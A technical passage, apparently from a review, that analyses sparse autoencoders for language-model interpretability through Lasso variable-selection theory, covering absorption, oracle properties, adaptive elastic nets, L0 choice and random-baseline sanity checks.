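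Javanmard and Montanari measure the gain on a problem with k independent active variables and one inactive variable that has correlation a with each. The Lasso fails once a exceeds 1/k, whereas the Gauss-Lasso works for a up to nearly 1/√k. For k = 64, the limit on a rises from 0.016 to 0.125. Adaptive penalties, which are smaller for variables with large coefficients in a first fit, can also avoid the original condition.

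However, the exact normalised sum of k orthogonal atoms has a = 1/√k, just outside the range the Gauss-Lasso can handle. Refitting can't separate an atom from others that add up to it exactly. Absorption produces this kind of composite atom, since the composite reduces the L1 penalty most when it can replace the original atoms without any loss in reconstruction. The Gauss-Lasso also requires knowing k, and a standard SAE has no refitting step.

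Screening is a weaker goal than exact selection, because the method must keep all the strong variables but may also keep a limited number of false ones. Zhang and Huang (2008), in *The Sparsity and Bias of the Lasso Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, prove that the Lasso achieves this under the sparse Riesz condition. This condition, like restricted isometry, limits the eigenvalues of the table of inner products for every set of variables up to a certain size. Let C be the ratio of the upper limit to the lower one. If k coefficients are nonzero, then with high probability the Lasso selects at most (2 + 4C)k variables, including every variable whose coefficient exceeds a threshold proportional to λ√k.

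Even in the ideal case of C = 1, the theorem allows 384 selected latents for 64 true ones, so up to 320 could be false. The strength threshold would be about 19 times the penalty, which must be at least 0.098 at the noise level of the Llama example. That puts the threshold at about 1.85, while the whole activation has length 1. The Riesz condition must also hold for sets of more than (2 + 4C)k atoms. With random atoms in 4,096 dimensions, that is possible only up to k = 27 or so, even if the worst set of atoms were no worse than a typical one. Zhang and Huang say that their constants are not sharp, so the Lasso may well screen better than this, but the theorem doesn't guarantee anything at these sizes.

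An exact composite also prevents screening. It makes three atoms linearly dependent, so the lower eigenvalue limit is zero and the theorem does not apply. In the equal-strength example, the Lasso drops both true atoms no matter how strong they are. A researcher may be able to remove a false extra latent by refitting or by testing its effect on the model. But after absorption, the code lacks the general latent, and a procedure that examines only the selected latents can't recover it.

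## Oracle properties and the removal of shrinkage

Even when the Lasso selects exactly the right atoms, it shrinks their coefficients toward zero. In the Llama example with 64 active latents, the smallest workable penalty was about 0.062 and a typical coefficient was about 0.095. If the atoms were nearly orthogonal, the Lasso would therefore remove about two thirds of a typical coefficient.

*A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (Fan and Lv, 2009) explains that shrinkage is also why a λ tuned for accuracy lets in false variables, since tuning favors a smaller λ to reduce bias.

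### Penalties that level off

With orthogonal atoms of length 1, each coefficient β minimises ½(β − u)² + p(β), where u is the atom's inner product with the activation and p is the penalty. A positive coefficient satisfies β = u − p′(β), so the penalty shrinks it by the penalty's slope at β. The L1 penalty λ|β| has slope λ at every positive β, so it shrinks a coefficient of 100 by as much as a coefficient of 2.

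Fan and Li (2001), in *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, wanted estimators that set small coefficients to zero, leave large ones almost unchanged and vary continuously with the data. Their smoothly clipped absolute deviation penalty (SCAD) starts like the L1 penalty and then levels off:

p′(t) = λ for t ≤ λ, (aλ − t)/(a − 1) for λ < t ≤ aλ, and 0 for larger t.

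The usual choice is a = 3.7. The minimax concave penalty (MCP) starts levelling off immediately, with p′(t) = λ − t/a up to t = aλ and 0 after that. The adaptive Lasso, which Zou (2006) proposed in *The Adaptive Lasso and Its Oracle Properties*, keeps an L1 penalty but gives each coefficient its own slope, λ/|β̂ⱼ|^γ, where β̂ⱼ is a first estimate of the coefficient and γ is a positive constant. Coefficients with large first estimates therefore receive a lighter penalty.

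The table applies these rules with λ = 1, using u itself as the adaptive Lasso's first estimate:

| Rule | u = 5.2 | u = 2.9 | u = 1.2 | u = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 4.20 | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0 |
| SCAD, a = 3.7 | 5.20 | 2.43 | 0.20 | 0 |
| MCP, a = 2 | 5.20 | 2.90 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Adaptive Lasso, γ = 1 | 5.01 | 2.56 | 0.37 | 0 |
| Hard thresholding | 5.20 | 2.90 | 1.20 | 0 |

In the earlier four-variable example, the true coefficients were (5, 3, 0, 0) and u was (5.2, 2.9, 0.4, −0.2). Someone who knew the support would report (5.2, 2.9, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.05. MCP returns the same answer, whereas the Lasso's error is at least 0.29 once λ is large enough to exclude both false variables.

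Fan and Li turned this comparison into a formal standard, the oracle property. An estimator has it if, as the number of observations n grows:

- the chance of selecting exactly the true support tends to 1, and
- the estimates of the nonzero coefficients have the same limiting distribution as if the support had been known beforehand.

Zou proved that the Lasso can't meet both requirements. If the columns of X are not rescaled as n grows, the noise in a false variable's inner product with the response grows like √n, so λ must grow faster than √n to exclude all false variables. But the bias in the true coefficients is about λ/n, which is then larger than the ordinary estimation error of about 1/√n. SCAD avoids this conflict because its penalty has zero slope for large coefficients. However, SCAD's optimization problem, unlike the adaptive Lasso's, is not convex, so an algorithm can stop at a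 local minimum when atoms overlap.

### The first estimate

The adaptive Lasso achieves the oracle property by penalizing false variables increasingly more than true ones as the sample size n grows. If the first estimate is ordinary least squares, a false variable's estimate is about 1/√n in size, so its weight grows like n^(γ/2), while a true variable's weight approaches a constant. With a suitable λ, the penalty on false variables is then large relative to the noise, and the penalty on true variables is negligible.

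This also relaxes the irrepresentable condition. Repeating its derivation with weights gives

|⟨dⱼ, A(AᵀA)⁻¹(w∘s)⟩| < wⱼ for every inactive atom j,

where w∘s is the list of signs, each multiplied by its active atom's weight. However well the active atoms mimic atom j, a large enough wⱼ keeps it out. Zou tested this with three active variables that had a correlation of −0.39 with one another and 0.23 with a single inactive variable. The inactive variable's unweighted value is 3.14, far above the limit of 1. The true support appeared at some penalty in only 51% to 55% of the Lasso's runs, even as n rose from 60 to 300 and the noise fell. For the adaptive Lasso with γ = 1, the rate rose from 67% to 100%.

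All of this depends on the first estimate. Least squares has no unique solution when a dictionary has more atoms than dimensions. Zou suggested ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients, but left open whether it is accurate enough. *High-dimensional Linear IV with BRIDGE and Adaptive LASSO* calls a good first estimate a "strong prerequisite" when variables outnumber observations.

That 2025 paper assumes an estimate that shrinks to zero for all the false variables together but not for the true ones. Huang and colleagues proved an oracle result for this setting in 2008, but *Adaptive sparse group LASSO in quantile regression* (2019) notes that they needed partial orthogonality, meaning that false variables are only weakly correlated with true ones. That condition again limits how closely active atoms may approximate inactive ones.

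When the first estimate is poor, the adaptive step can strengthen the Lasso's preference for a wrong code, as it does in the earlier example with the composite atom c = (v₁ + v₂)/√2. For the activation 2v₁ + v₂, ridge regression with a very small penalty gives first estimates of 1.25 for v₁, 0.25 for v₂ and 1.06 for c. With γ = 1, the weights are 0.80, 4.00 and 0.94. The weighted penalty is then 5.6 for the true code and 2.13 for the wrong code, √2·c + v₁. Without weights, the penalties were 3 and 2.41.

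Starting from the Lasso doesn't help either, because its estimate for v₂ is zero, which makes the weight infinite. Fan and Lv call zero an absorbing state of the repeated adaptive Lasso, since a coefficient that reaches zero can never become nonzero again. SCAD and MCP don't have this problem because their slope at zero is λ, which is finite.

### SAE designs that avoid shrinkage

SAE researchers dealt with shrinkage mainly by changing the encoder. Gated SAEs, introduced in 2024, use separate parts of the encoder to determine which latents are active and how strongly they activate. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs, from the same year, avoid shrinkage by hard thresholding.

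The 2024 comparisons between these designs and L1 SAEs are now mostly of historical interest. In May 2026, Chaudhry and colleagues described JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK as the state of the art in efficiency. The 2026 experiments covered so far mostly use TopK as the baseline. Matryoshka SAEs, a 2025 design that trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, also use hard selection.

None of these designs was introduced with an oracle theorem. Hard thresholding has the oracle property when variables are orthogonal, but Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, note that it loses the property when they are not. For example, if two active atoms each have strength 1 and an inner product of 0.2, an encoder that computes inner products with the atoms returns 1.2 for both. Someone who knew which atoms were active would refit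 by least squares and get 1 for both. Training can adjust the encoder for overlaps that occur often, but one fixed matrix can't refit every set of active atoms, so an SAE without shrinkage may still give the wrong strengths.

### An adaptive elastic net for activations

Chaudhry and colleagues brought the classical remedy to SAEs more directly. Their adaptive elastic net SAE minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ₁(w₁|z₁| + … + wₘ|zₘ|) + λ₂‖z‖².

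The squared penalty comes from the elastic net, which Zou and Hastie proposed in 2005 for correlated variables. If two atoms are identical, the L1 penalty is the same however a coefficient is split between them, so the split is arbitrary. The squared penalty is smallest when the split is equal, which makes the solution unique.

Zou and Zhang (2009), in *On the Adaptive Elastic-Net with a Diverging Number of Parameters*, added adaptive weights to the elastic net and proved an oracle property. In a simulation with 100 observations and 81 highly correlated variables, 27 of them true, the adaptive elastic net missed 2.4 true variables on average, compared with 7.2 for the adaptive Lasso and 0.7 for the plain Lasso. The plain Lasso admitted more false variables, about 3.3 against 0.3 for each adaptive method. But the theorem requires the smallest eigenvalue of XᵀX/n to stay above a positive constant,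 which is impossible with more variables than observations, so it doesn't apply to any overcomplete dictionary.

A language model SAE can't run a separate first regression for every token, so Chaudhry and colleagues use a running average of each latent's activation over the training data. They compare it with a reference value, the mean of these averages over the top 5% of latents:

wᵢ = (reference / average of latent i)^γ, kept between 0.01 and 10.

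On Llama, γ was 0.5, so a latent with a quarter of the reference average has weight 2, and one with 1% or less has weight 10. All weights are equal for the first 4,000 training steps, so that useful latents that start poorly have time to become active.

These weights can't remove shrinkage for most latents. Any latent outside the top 5% has an average at or below the reference, so its weight is at least 1 (ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) and its penalty is at least as large as under a plain L1 penalty with the same λ₁. On Pythia-70M at an L0 near 128, the total absolute size of the reconstruction was 87.6% of the original's for the adaptive elastic net and 95.4% for TopK. An incomplete reconstruction is expected to be smaller than the original even without shrinkage. If we ignore the mean activation, its relative length would be about the square root of the variance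 explained, which is 0.95 for TopK and 0.92 for the adaptive elastic net. TopK therefore shows almost no shrinkage, while the adaptive elastic net still shrinks the reconstruction by about 5%.

The paper also attributes the more even use of latents to heavier penalties on frequently active ones, but its formula gives those latents lighter penalties. The squared penalty, which spreads activation over correlated latents, is a more plausible explanation.

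### The stability theorem

Chaudhry and colleagues prove that the squared penalty limits how fast the best code can change. Fix the dictionary and the weights, and let Δz be the difference between the best codes for two activations that differ by Δx. Each code satisfies an optimality equation. Subtracting one equation from the other and taking the inner product with Δz leaves an L1 term that can't be negative, because the penalty is convex. Dropping it gives

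‖DΔz‖² + 2λ₂‖Δz‖² ≤ ‖Δx‖·‖DΔz‖.

The right-hand side is at most ‖DΔz‖² + ‖Δx‖²/4, so

‖Δz‖ ≤ ‖Δx‖ / (2√(2λ₂)).

The bound holds for any dictionary, however coherent. But with λ₂ = 0.0001, the value used on Llama, it is about 35‖Δx‖, so a 2% change in an activation could alter the code by roughly the code's entire length. A larger λ₂ would give a tighter bound but denser codes. The theorem also applies only to the exact minimiser, not to the output of the trained one-pass encoder.

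### Support recovery without irrepresentability

The more ambitious theorem states that the method recovers the true support, and removes L1 shrinkage, without the irrepresentable condition. The support here is global, meaning the set of latents with a nonzero average activation over the whole dataset. The theorem takes the dictionary as given and makes three assumptions:

- Every true latent has an average activation above some positive constant.
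- The running averages converge to the true average activations.
- The L1 penalty λ₁wᵢ vanishes for true latents and grows without limit for all others.

Under these conditions, the limiting loss puts no L1 penalty on true latents and an infinite one on false latents, so its minimiser uses only true latents.

The theorem depends mostly on the second assumption, that the first estimate is consistent. In the classical adaptive Lasso, that estimate comes from least squares, which is known to be consistent. Here the running averages come from the SAE that the weights are meant to correct, and its first 4,000 steps use an ordinary L1 penalty with a small squared term. If a false latent is active during that period, its average is positive and its weight is finite, and nothing in the theorem implies that the average would fall to zero. A true latent that dies early receives the maximum weight.

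The third assumption conflicts with the purpose of an SAE. Without an L1 penalty on the true latents, the limiting code for a token is a nonnegative ridge regression on all of them. At its minimum, a latent's activation is ⟨dᵢ, r⟩/(2λ₂) if that number is positive and zero otherwise, where r is the residual. The Llama SAE with an L0 near 64 had about 72,000 live latents. If their atoms pointed in random directions, about half, or 36,000, would be active on each token. The trained SAE had 69 active latents per token, so the penalty on its live latents had not vanished.

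The upper end of the assumption looks doubtful as well. Chaudhry and colleagues state that, in practice, λ₁ times the maximum weight should be much greater than 1. In their Pythia experiments it was at most 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. (A smaller value might be enough to keep false latents inactive, depending on the scale of the activations.)

Interpretability researchers mostly need the support on each token, which the theorem doesn't address. If v₁, v₂ and their composite are each active somewhere in the data, all three belong to the global support and have finite weights. Choosing among them on a given token again depends on the weighted irrepresentable condition.

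The weights might still reduce absorption. If a general latent has weight w₁ and a more specific one w₂, the earlier penalty on a token with both features becomes w₁(1 − δ) + w₂√(1 + δ²), where δ is the fraction of the general feature that the specific atom absorbs. With equal weights, the penalty is lowest when absorption is complete (δ = 1). If the specific latent's average activation is a hundredth of the general one's and γ = 0.5, then w₁/w₂ = 0.1 and the penalty is lowest at a δ of about 0.1. The benefit disappears if both latents are rare enough to have the maximum weight. Chaudhry and colleagues left interpretability to future work, so they did not test this prediction.

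### Dead latents and explained variance

The table compares the adaptive elastic net (AEN) with TopK at similar sparsities. The synthetic data come from the earlier experiment with highly correlated atoms.

| Data | L0 | Dead, TopK | Dead, AEN | Variance explained, TopK | Variance explained, AEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, coherent | about 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| | about 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.547 | 0.665 |
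| Pythia-70M | about 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| | about 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| | about 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| | about 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| | about 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

On the synthetic data, the new method was better on both measures. But the data used all 1,024 atoms equally often and contained no noise, so the true global support was the whole dictionary, and an SAE with 41% of its latents dead has not recovered that support. This doesn't refute the theorem, which assumes the right dictionary and correct running averages, but it shows that training didn't meet those assumptions even in a controlled setting.

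Both the adaptive weights and the squared penalty seem necessary. On the same data, most configurations of the adaptive Lasso alone collapsed to fewer than two active latents. On Pythia, the elastic net without adaptive weights produced codes with more than 200 active latents.

On the language models, the method usually had fewer dead latents but always explained less variance. The gap was large on Llama, where the adaptive elastic net explained 47% of the variance with 126 active latents, less than TopK explained with 32. The comparison of dead latents is biased towards the new method, because the TopK baseline lacked the usual mechanisms for reviving them.

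A latent can be live without being correct. At an L0 near 128 on Pythia, the most active 10% of latents accounted for 86% of activity under TopK and 48% under the adaptive elastic net. Chaudhry and colleagues treat the lower figure as better, but they also point out that word frequencies follow a power law. If the frequencies of the model's features do too, activity should be very uneven across the latents of a faithful dictionary.

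### Large errors near the threshold

Leeb and Pötscher object that even when an oracle theorem is valid, the property holds only pointwise, meaning for each fixed set of true coefficients as the sample size n grows, and that this hides large errors at any particular n.

Their model case is an estimator that Hodges devised in the 1950s. It estimates a mean from n observations with variance 1, using the sample average if that exceeds n^(−1/4) in absolute value and zero otherwise. For any fixed nonzero mean, the estimator almost always equals the sample average once n is large enough. If the mean is zero, the estimate is almost always exactly zero, so the estimator has the oracle property. When n = 10,000, the threshold is 0.1 and the sample average has a standard error of 0.01. If the true mean is 0.05, the estimator almost always returns zero, and its mean squared error is 25 times that of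 the sample average. The worst-case ratio over all possible means grows without limit as n increases.

Leeb and Pötscher prove that for every estimator that reliably sets true zeros to zero, the worst-case squared error, multiplied by n, grows without bound as n increases. Suppose the true coefficients are s/√n for some fixed s. Data from this model are so similar to data from a model with all coefficients zero that the estimator must still return zero with probability tending to 1. Its squared error, multiplied by n, is then at least about ‖s‖², and s can be as large as we like. For least squares, the same quantity stays bounded.

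Leeb and Pötscher also repeated a simulation that Fan and Li had used to support SCAD, but moved the zero coefficients slightly away from zero. The original coefficients for the eight variables were (3, 1.5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0). In the worst case, SCAD's error was about twice that of least squares at n = 60 and three times at n = 960. SCAD did well when every coefficient was either very close to zero or large, and poorly when some were in between.

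Wu and Zhou (2016), in *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection*, reach a similar conclusion without simulations. They construct simple estimators that have the oracle property but perform badly for some coefficient values, so the property alone isn't enough to recommend a method. *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator* raises the same concern about the adaptive Lasso.

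Zou proved a bound that is the best reply in this literature to the charge that the adaptive Lasso is unusually bad. The bound holds for a fixed number of orthogonal variables, whatever their coefficients. For m coefficients, the adaptive Lasso's squared error is at most about 2 log m + 5 + 4/γ times the error of someone who knows which coefficients are larger than the noise, plus a small term. No method can guarantee a factor much below 2 log m, so the adaptive Lasso is close to the best possible in the worst case. For 131,072 atoms and γ = 1, the adaptive Lasso's factor is about 33 and 2 log m is about 24. Not knowing the support can therefore increase the error greatly, even with the best method.

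Leeb and Pötscher concede that some shrinkage usually helps when there are many variables relative to observations. Their comparison with least squares doesn't carry over to an overcomplete dictionary, where least squares has no unique solution. In Zou's simulations with 20 observations and little noise, SCAD's prediction error was about half the Lasso's (0.218 against 0.414). With a lot of noise, the Lasso's error was 0.275, lower than SCAD's (0.428) and the adaptive Lasso's (0.336).

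### Weak features and rare features

Many features in a language model may be in the range where oracle results are least informative. In the Llama example, the earlier rough estimate puts about half of the active features below the noise threshold of 0.049. A method that sets a feature just below the threshold to zero makes a squared error of about 0.049², or about 24 times the noise variance. This is the factor 2 log m in Zou's bound, because the threshold is √(2 log m) times the noise standard deviation. Removing shrinkage makes the reported strength of clearly active features more accurate, but it does not reduce the error on features that the method sets to zero.

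Rare features raise a different problem because they may be strong whenever they occur. Chaudhry and colleagues defend their first assumption by arguing that a feature with a real effect on the model's output must have a substantial activation. This argument concerns the feature's strength on tokens where it is present, but the assumption and the weights concern its average over all tokens. A feature with strength 0.1 on one token in a million has an average of 0.0000001. Its latent would probably receive the maximum weight, so on the token where the feature occurs, the latent's penalty would be ten times that of a latent with the reference average.

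Some extra caution about rare features is reasonable, because it takes stronger evidence to conclude that a rarely active latent is active on a given token. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the strength needed to detect a feature that occurs with probability q is roughly σ√(2 log(1/q)). This threshold is about 1.7 times higher for a feature that occurs on one token in a million than for one that occurs on one in a hundred. A tenfold penalty is hard to justify on these grounds, and it could make the SAE miss rare features that the model represents strongly.

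## Why good reconstruction does not show that the right features were selected

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations. But reconstruction is a form of prediction, and a model can predict well without selecting the right variables.

### Prediction needs weaker conditions than selection

Suppose an activation is x = Dz* + ε, where z* is the true code, and let ẑ be the Lasso's code. Since ẑ minimises the Lasso's objective, the objective at ẑ is no larger than at z*. Expanding the squares gives

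½‖Dẑ − Dz*‖² ≤ ⟨ε, D(ẑ − z*)⟩ + λ‖z*‖₁ − λ‖ẑ‖₁.

If λ is at least as large as the noise's largest inner product with any atom, the first term on the right is at most λ(‖ẑ‖₁ + ‖z*‖₁). Therefore

‖Dẑ − Dz*‖² ≤ 4λ‖z*‖₁.

This bound holds for every dictionary, even one full of near-copies and composites. Statisticians call it a slow-rate bound because it shrinks only in proportion to λ, and therefore to the noise. A fast-rate bound, proportional to kλ², requires a restricted eigenvalue condition, which roughly means that no combination of atoms concentrated on the true support nearly cancels out. Neither bound requires the irrepresentable condition or a minimum signal strength. But the constants are loose. In the Llama example with 64 active latents, the slow-rate bound is about 1.2 for an activation of squared length 1, so it gives no useful guarantee.

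Selecting the wrong atoms can even improve prediction. In the earlier example with orthogonal atoms v₁ and v₂ and their composite c, the Lasso represents v₁ + v₂ by c alone, with a squared error of λ². Without c in the dictionary, the Lasso would select the two true atoms and shrink both, giving a squared error of 2λ².

The earlier four-variable example showed that tuning the penalty for prediction can also select false variables, and with orthogonal atoms it usually does. Suppose the true coefficients are large, and let M be the largest noise value among the false variables. Any λ of M or more excludes them all. In that range, the prediction error is the sum of (eⱼ − λ)² over the true variables, where eⱼ is the noise in coefficient j, counted as positive if it makes the coefficient larger. This sum falls as λ decreases toward the average of the eⱼ. That average is usually close to zero and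 well below M, so the best penalty for prediction selects at least one false variable.

With one true and one false variable, the penalty that predicts best selects exactly the right variables only a quarter of the time. More data does not help, because all the noise values shrink together. Hesterberg and colleagues credit examples of this pattern to two 2006 papers, by Meinshausen and Bühlmann and by Leng, Lin and Wahba. False variables do limited harm if their coefficients are small, so Hesterberg and colleagues suggest using the Lasso as a filter and then removing the extra variables in a second step.

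### Too few active latents

SAE researchers often make the opposite error by choosing a low L0 to keep codes short and easy to read. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that a low L0 also damages the atoms.

Their smallest experiment used five orthogonal features in 20 dimensions, each active on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. The first feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five features. The researchers then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The atoms for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When the correlation was −0.4, they gained a negative component, and when it was zero, the features did not mix. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of a "Harry Potter"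 feature because the two rarely occur together.

Regression has a similar problem called omitted variable bias. If an analyst leaves out a true variable, the coefficients of variables correlated with it change to compensate. In an SAE, training also adjusts the atoms, so the bias enters the dictionary itself.

A larger experiment had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true features. A plot of reconstruction against sparsity, the usual way to compare SAE designs, would therefore lead a researcher to reject the correct dictionary.

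Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error if L0 is too low. Take a TopK SAE without biases whose atoms are exactly the true, orthogonal features and whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. Now tilt atom i slightly towards feature j, by an amount t. On some tokens, latent i is active and feature j is present but did not make the top k. If the two features have strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, the error in their plane on such a token is

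(mⱼ − t·mᵢ)² / (1 + t²).

At t = 0 its slope is −2mᵢmⱼ, so a small tilt reduces the error. On all other tokens, the tilt adds error at most proportional to t², which is negligible when t is small. Training therefore moves away from the correct dictionary whenever some token has more than k active features. For a plain TopK SAE, this happens even if k equals the average number of active features, because some tokens have more than the average.

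The theorem does not fully explain the experiments. Because strengths are positive, it predicts a positive tilt for every pair of features that occur together, whatever their correlation. In the experiments, mixing was absent for uncorrelated features and negative for negatively correlated ones. The decoder bias, which the theorem leaves out, probably accounts for the difference. The bias can supply the average amount of a missing feature, so tilting helps only if that feature tends to be above or below its average when latent i is active.

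In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's two-feature example, a dictionary with a wrong feature can reconstruct every input perfectly. The first feature occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both occur together on another 40%, and neither occurs on the rest. Only one latent may be active at a time. When both features have strength 1, the correct dictionary has an average error of 0.4. They show that mixing the second feature into the first atom lowers this to 0.154, but they keep the second atom fixed at the second feature. A dictionary containing the first feature and the normalised sum of both, the same composite that absorption produces, would have no error.

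### Too low or too high

In the 50-feature experiment, an L0 that was too high did less damage than one that was too low. At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, whereas at 5 every latent was affected. SAEs whose L0 gradually fell from 20 to 11 during training learned the correct features, but those whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many wrong ones.

The Lasso has a similar asymmetry, since a second step can remove extra variables but can't restore missing ones. In an SAE, having too few active latents also distorts the remaining atoms.

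A large excess can still be very harmful. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes 200 training runs on synthetic data. The learned codes were about ten times as dense as the true ones, and reconstruction error was close to the lowest possible. But on average, fewer than 4% of the features had an atom with a cosine similarity above 0.95, and only 44 runs recovered even one feature that accurately. With the best penalty tested, 23 of 256 features had an atom with a similarity above 0.90.

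To find a suitable L0 without knowing the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of atoms. A feature that leaks into many atoms, with weight γᵢ in atom i, adds about γᵢγⱼ to the inner product of atoms i and j. In the 50-feature experiment, the average similarity was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, the average similarity between pairs of latents rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that used only a few latents to detect known concepts also worked best near 200. Most open SAEs have an L0 below 100. On one Gemma layer, the curve was almost flat over a wide range above 200, so they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are too low. The measure would also miss most absorption, since a few composite atoms barely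 change an average over 537 million pairs.

A single L0 may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some of the Gemma latents seemed cleaner than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. BatchTopK applies one threshold to all latents, whereas JumpReLU sets a separate threshold for each. This may be why JumpReLU performed better at high L0.

An L0 of 200 creates a problem for selection on individual tokens. By Wainwright's threshold, the Lasso can recover at most 105 active features on Gemma and 93 on Llama with random atoms at these sizes, even without noise. If about 200 features are active, a researcher could learn good atoms and still be unable to tell reliably which ones make up a given activation. However, the evidence for 200 is indirect, because it shows where the dictionaries look best, which may differ from the number of features the model uses.

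Choosing the right L0 also does not fix a dictionary that is too small. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the best L0 fell to about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features that were active at once. Even at that L0, the atoms contained parts of the features that had no latent, an effect earlier work had named feature hedging. If language models have more features than any SAE has latents, some hedging is likely in every SAE.

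### Low recovery at the correct L0

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave SAEs the correct size and L0. Their synthetic activations had 100 dimensions and 3,200 features with random directions, with about 20 features active at a time. They counted a feature as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all 3,200 features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3 of them, although it and two other designs explained about 67% of the variance. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

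The results show that explaining 71% of the variance does not imply recovering the true features. They are a poor guide to how many features SAEs recover in language models, because this selection problem is unusually hard. In 100 dimensions with 3,200 random atoms, the Lasso can recover at most 5 active features even when given the dictionary, and these data had 20. The paper matched the ratio of latents to dimensions used in practice, but the recovery threshold depends much more on the ratio of dimensions to active features. That ratio was 5 here, compared with 14 for a Gemma 2 2B SAE with an L0 of 160.

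TopK's success is surprising for the same reason. If an encoder only took inner products with the true directions, dozens of inactive atoms would match a typical activation better than an average active atom does. TopK must therefore have learned nearly all the directions while making many errors about which features were active.

### Comparing trained SAEs with random ones

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B and compared them with three baselines in which part of the SAE was random:

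- In the frozen decoder, the atoms were random and fixed, and only the encoder learned.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the atoms could learn but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. The encoder was unrestricted.
- In the frozen encoder, the encoder directions were random and fixed, while the thresholds and atoms learned.

The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 160. The probing columns give the accuracy of classifiers that use one or five latents to detect known concepts. Causal editing measures whether swapping latents changes one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without changing others.

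| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In a fourth test, one language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict where the latent would be active. Accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

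According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. But the probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which did poorly on editing, and the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which did poorly on probing. Across all the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on probing and editing, and in all 30 on variance explained.

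An edit with no effect would also score about 0.5 on the editing score, which averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same. One baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527. On Gemma, the frozen decoder's improvement over 0.5 was about a quarter of the trained SAE's.

The soft-frozen decoder matched the trained SAE on editing, but it is much less random than its name suggests. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random start can still have a similarity of about 0.6 to any direction it learns. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature being close enough to any atom's random start for the atom to reach it is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which rules out an exact match but not a similarity of 0.6. That similarity is about 29 times the typical similarity between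 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

Their follow-up experiment supports the same conclusion. When they required atoms to have a similarity of 0.95 to their starting direction, the atoms could still reach a similarity of about 0.31 to a learned direction. The editing score was 0.681, compared with at most 0.562 for completely fixed random atoms. A small learned component therefore seems to provide most of the benefit.

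The frozen decoder is the more informative comparison for probing. Probing and automated descriptions use only the latents' activations, and the encoder that produces those activations can still learn when the decoder is frozen. A high score on either test is therefore weak evidence that the atoms are correct. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

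### A more realistic synthetic test

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a larger set of synthetic activations, built from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Some features are much more common than others, many are correlated, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies in which a more specific feature can occur only with its parent. With a random dictionary of this size, the Lasso could recover up to 37 active features, so selecting the right features is just about feasible here.

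Of five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each, Matryoshka SAEs had the best latents but reconstructed poorly. Their best average F1 score for detecting the matching feature was about 0.88. Supervised classifiers trained directly on the activations averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A linear classifier could therefore recover information that the SAEs, trained without labels, missed.

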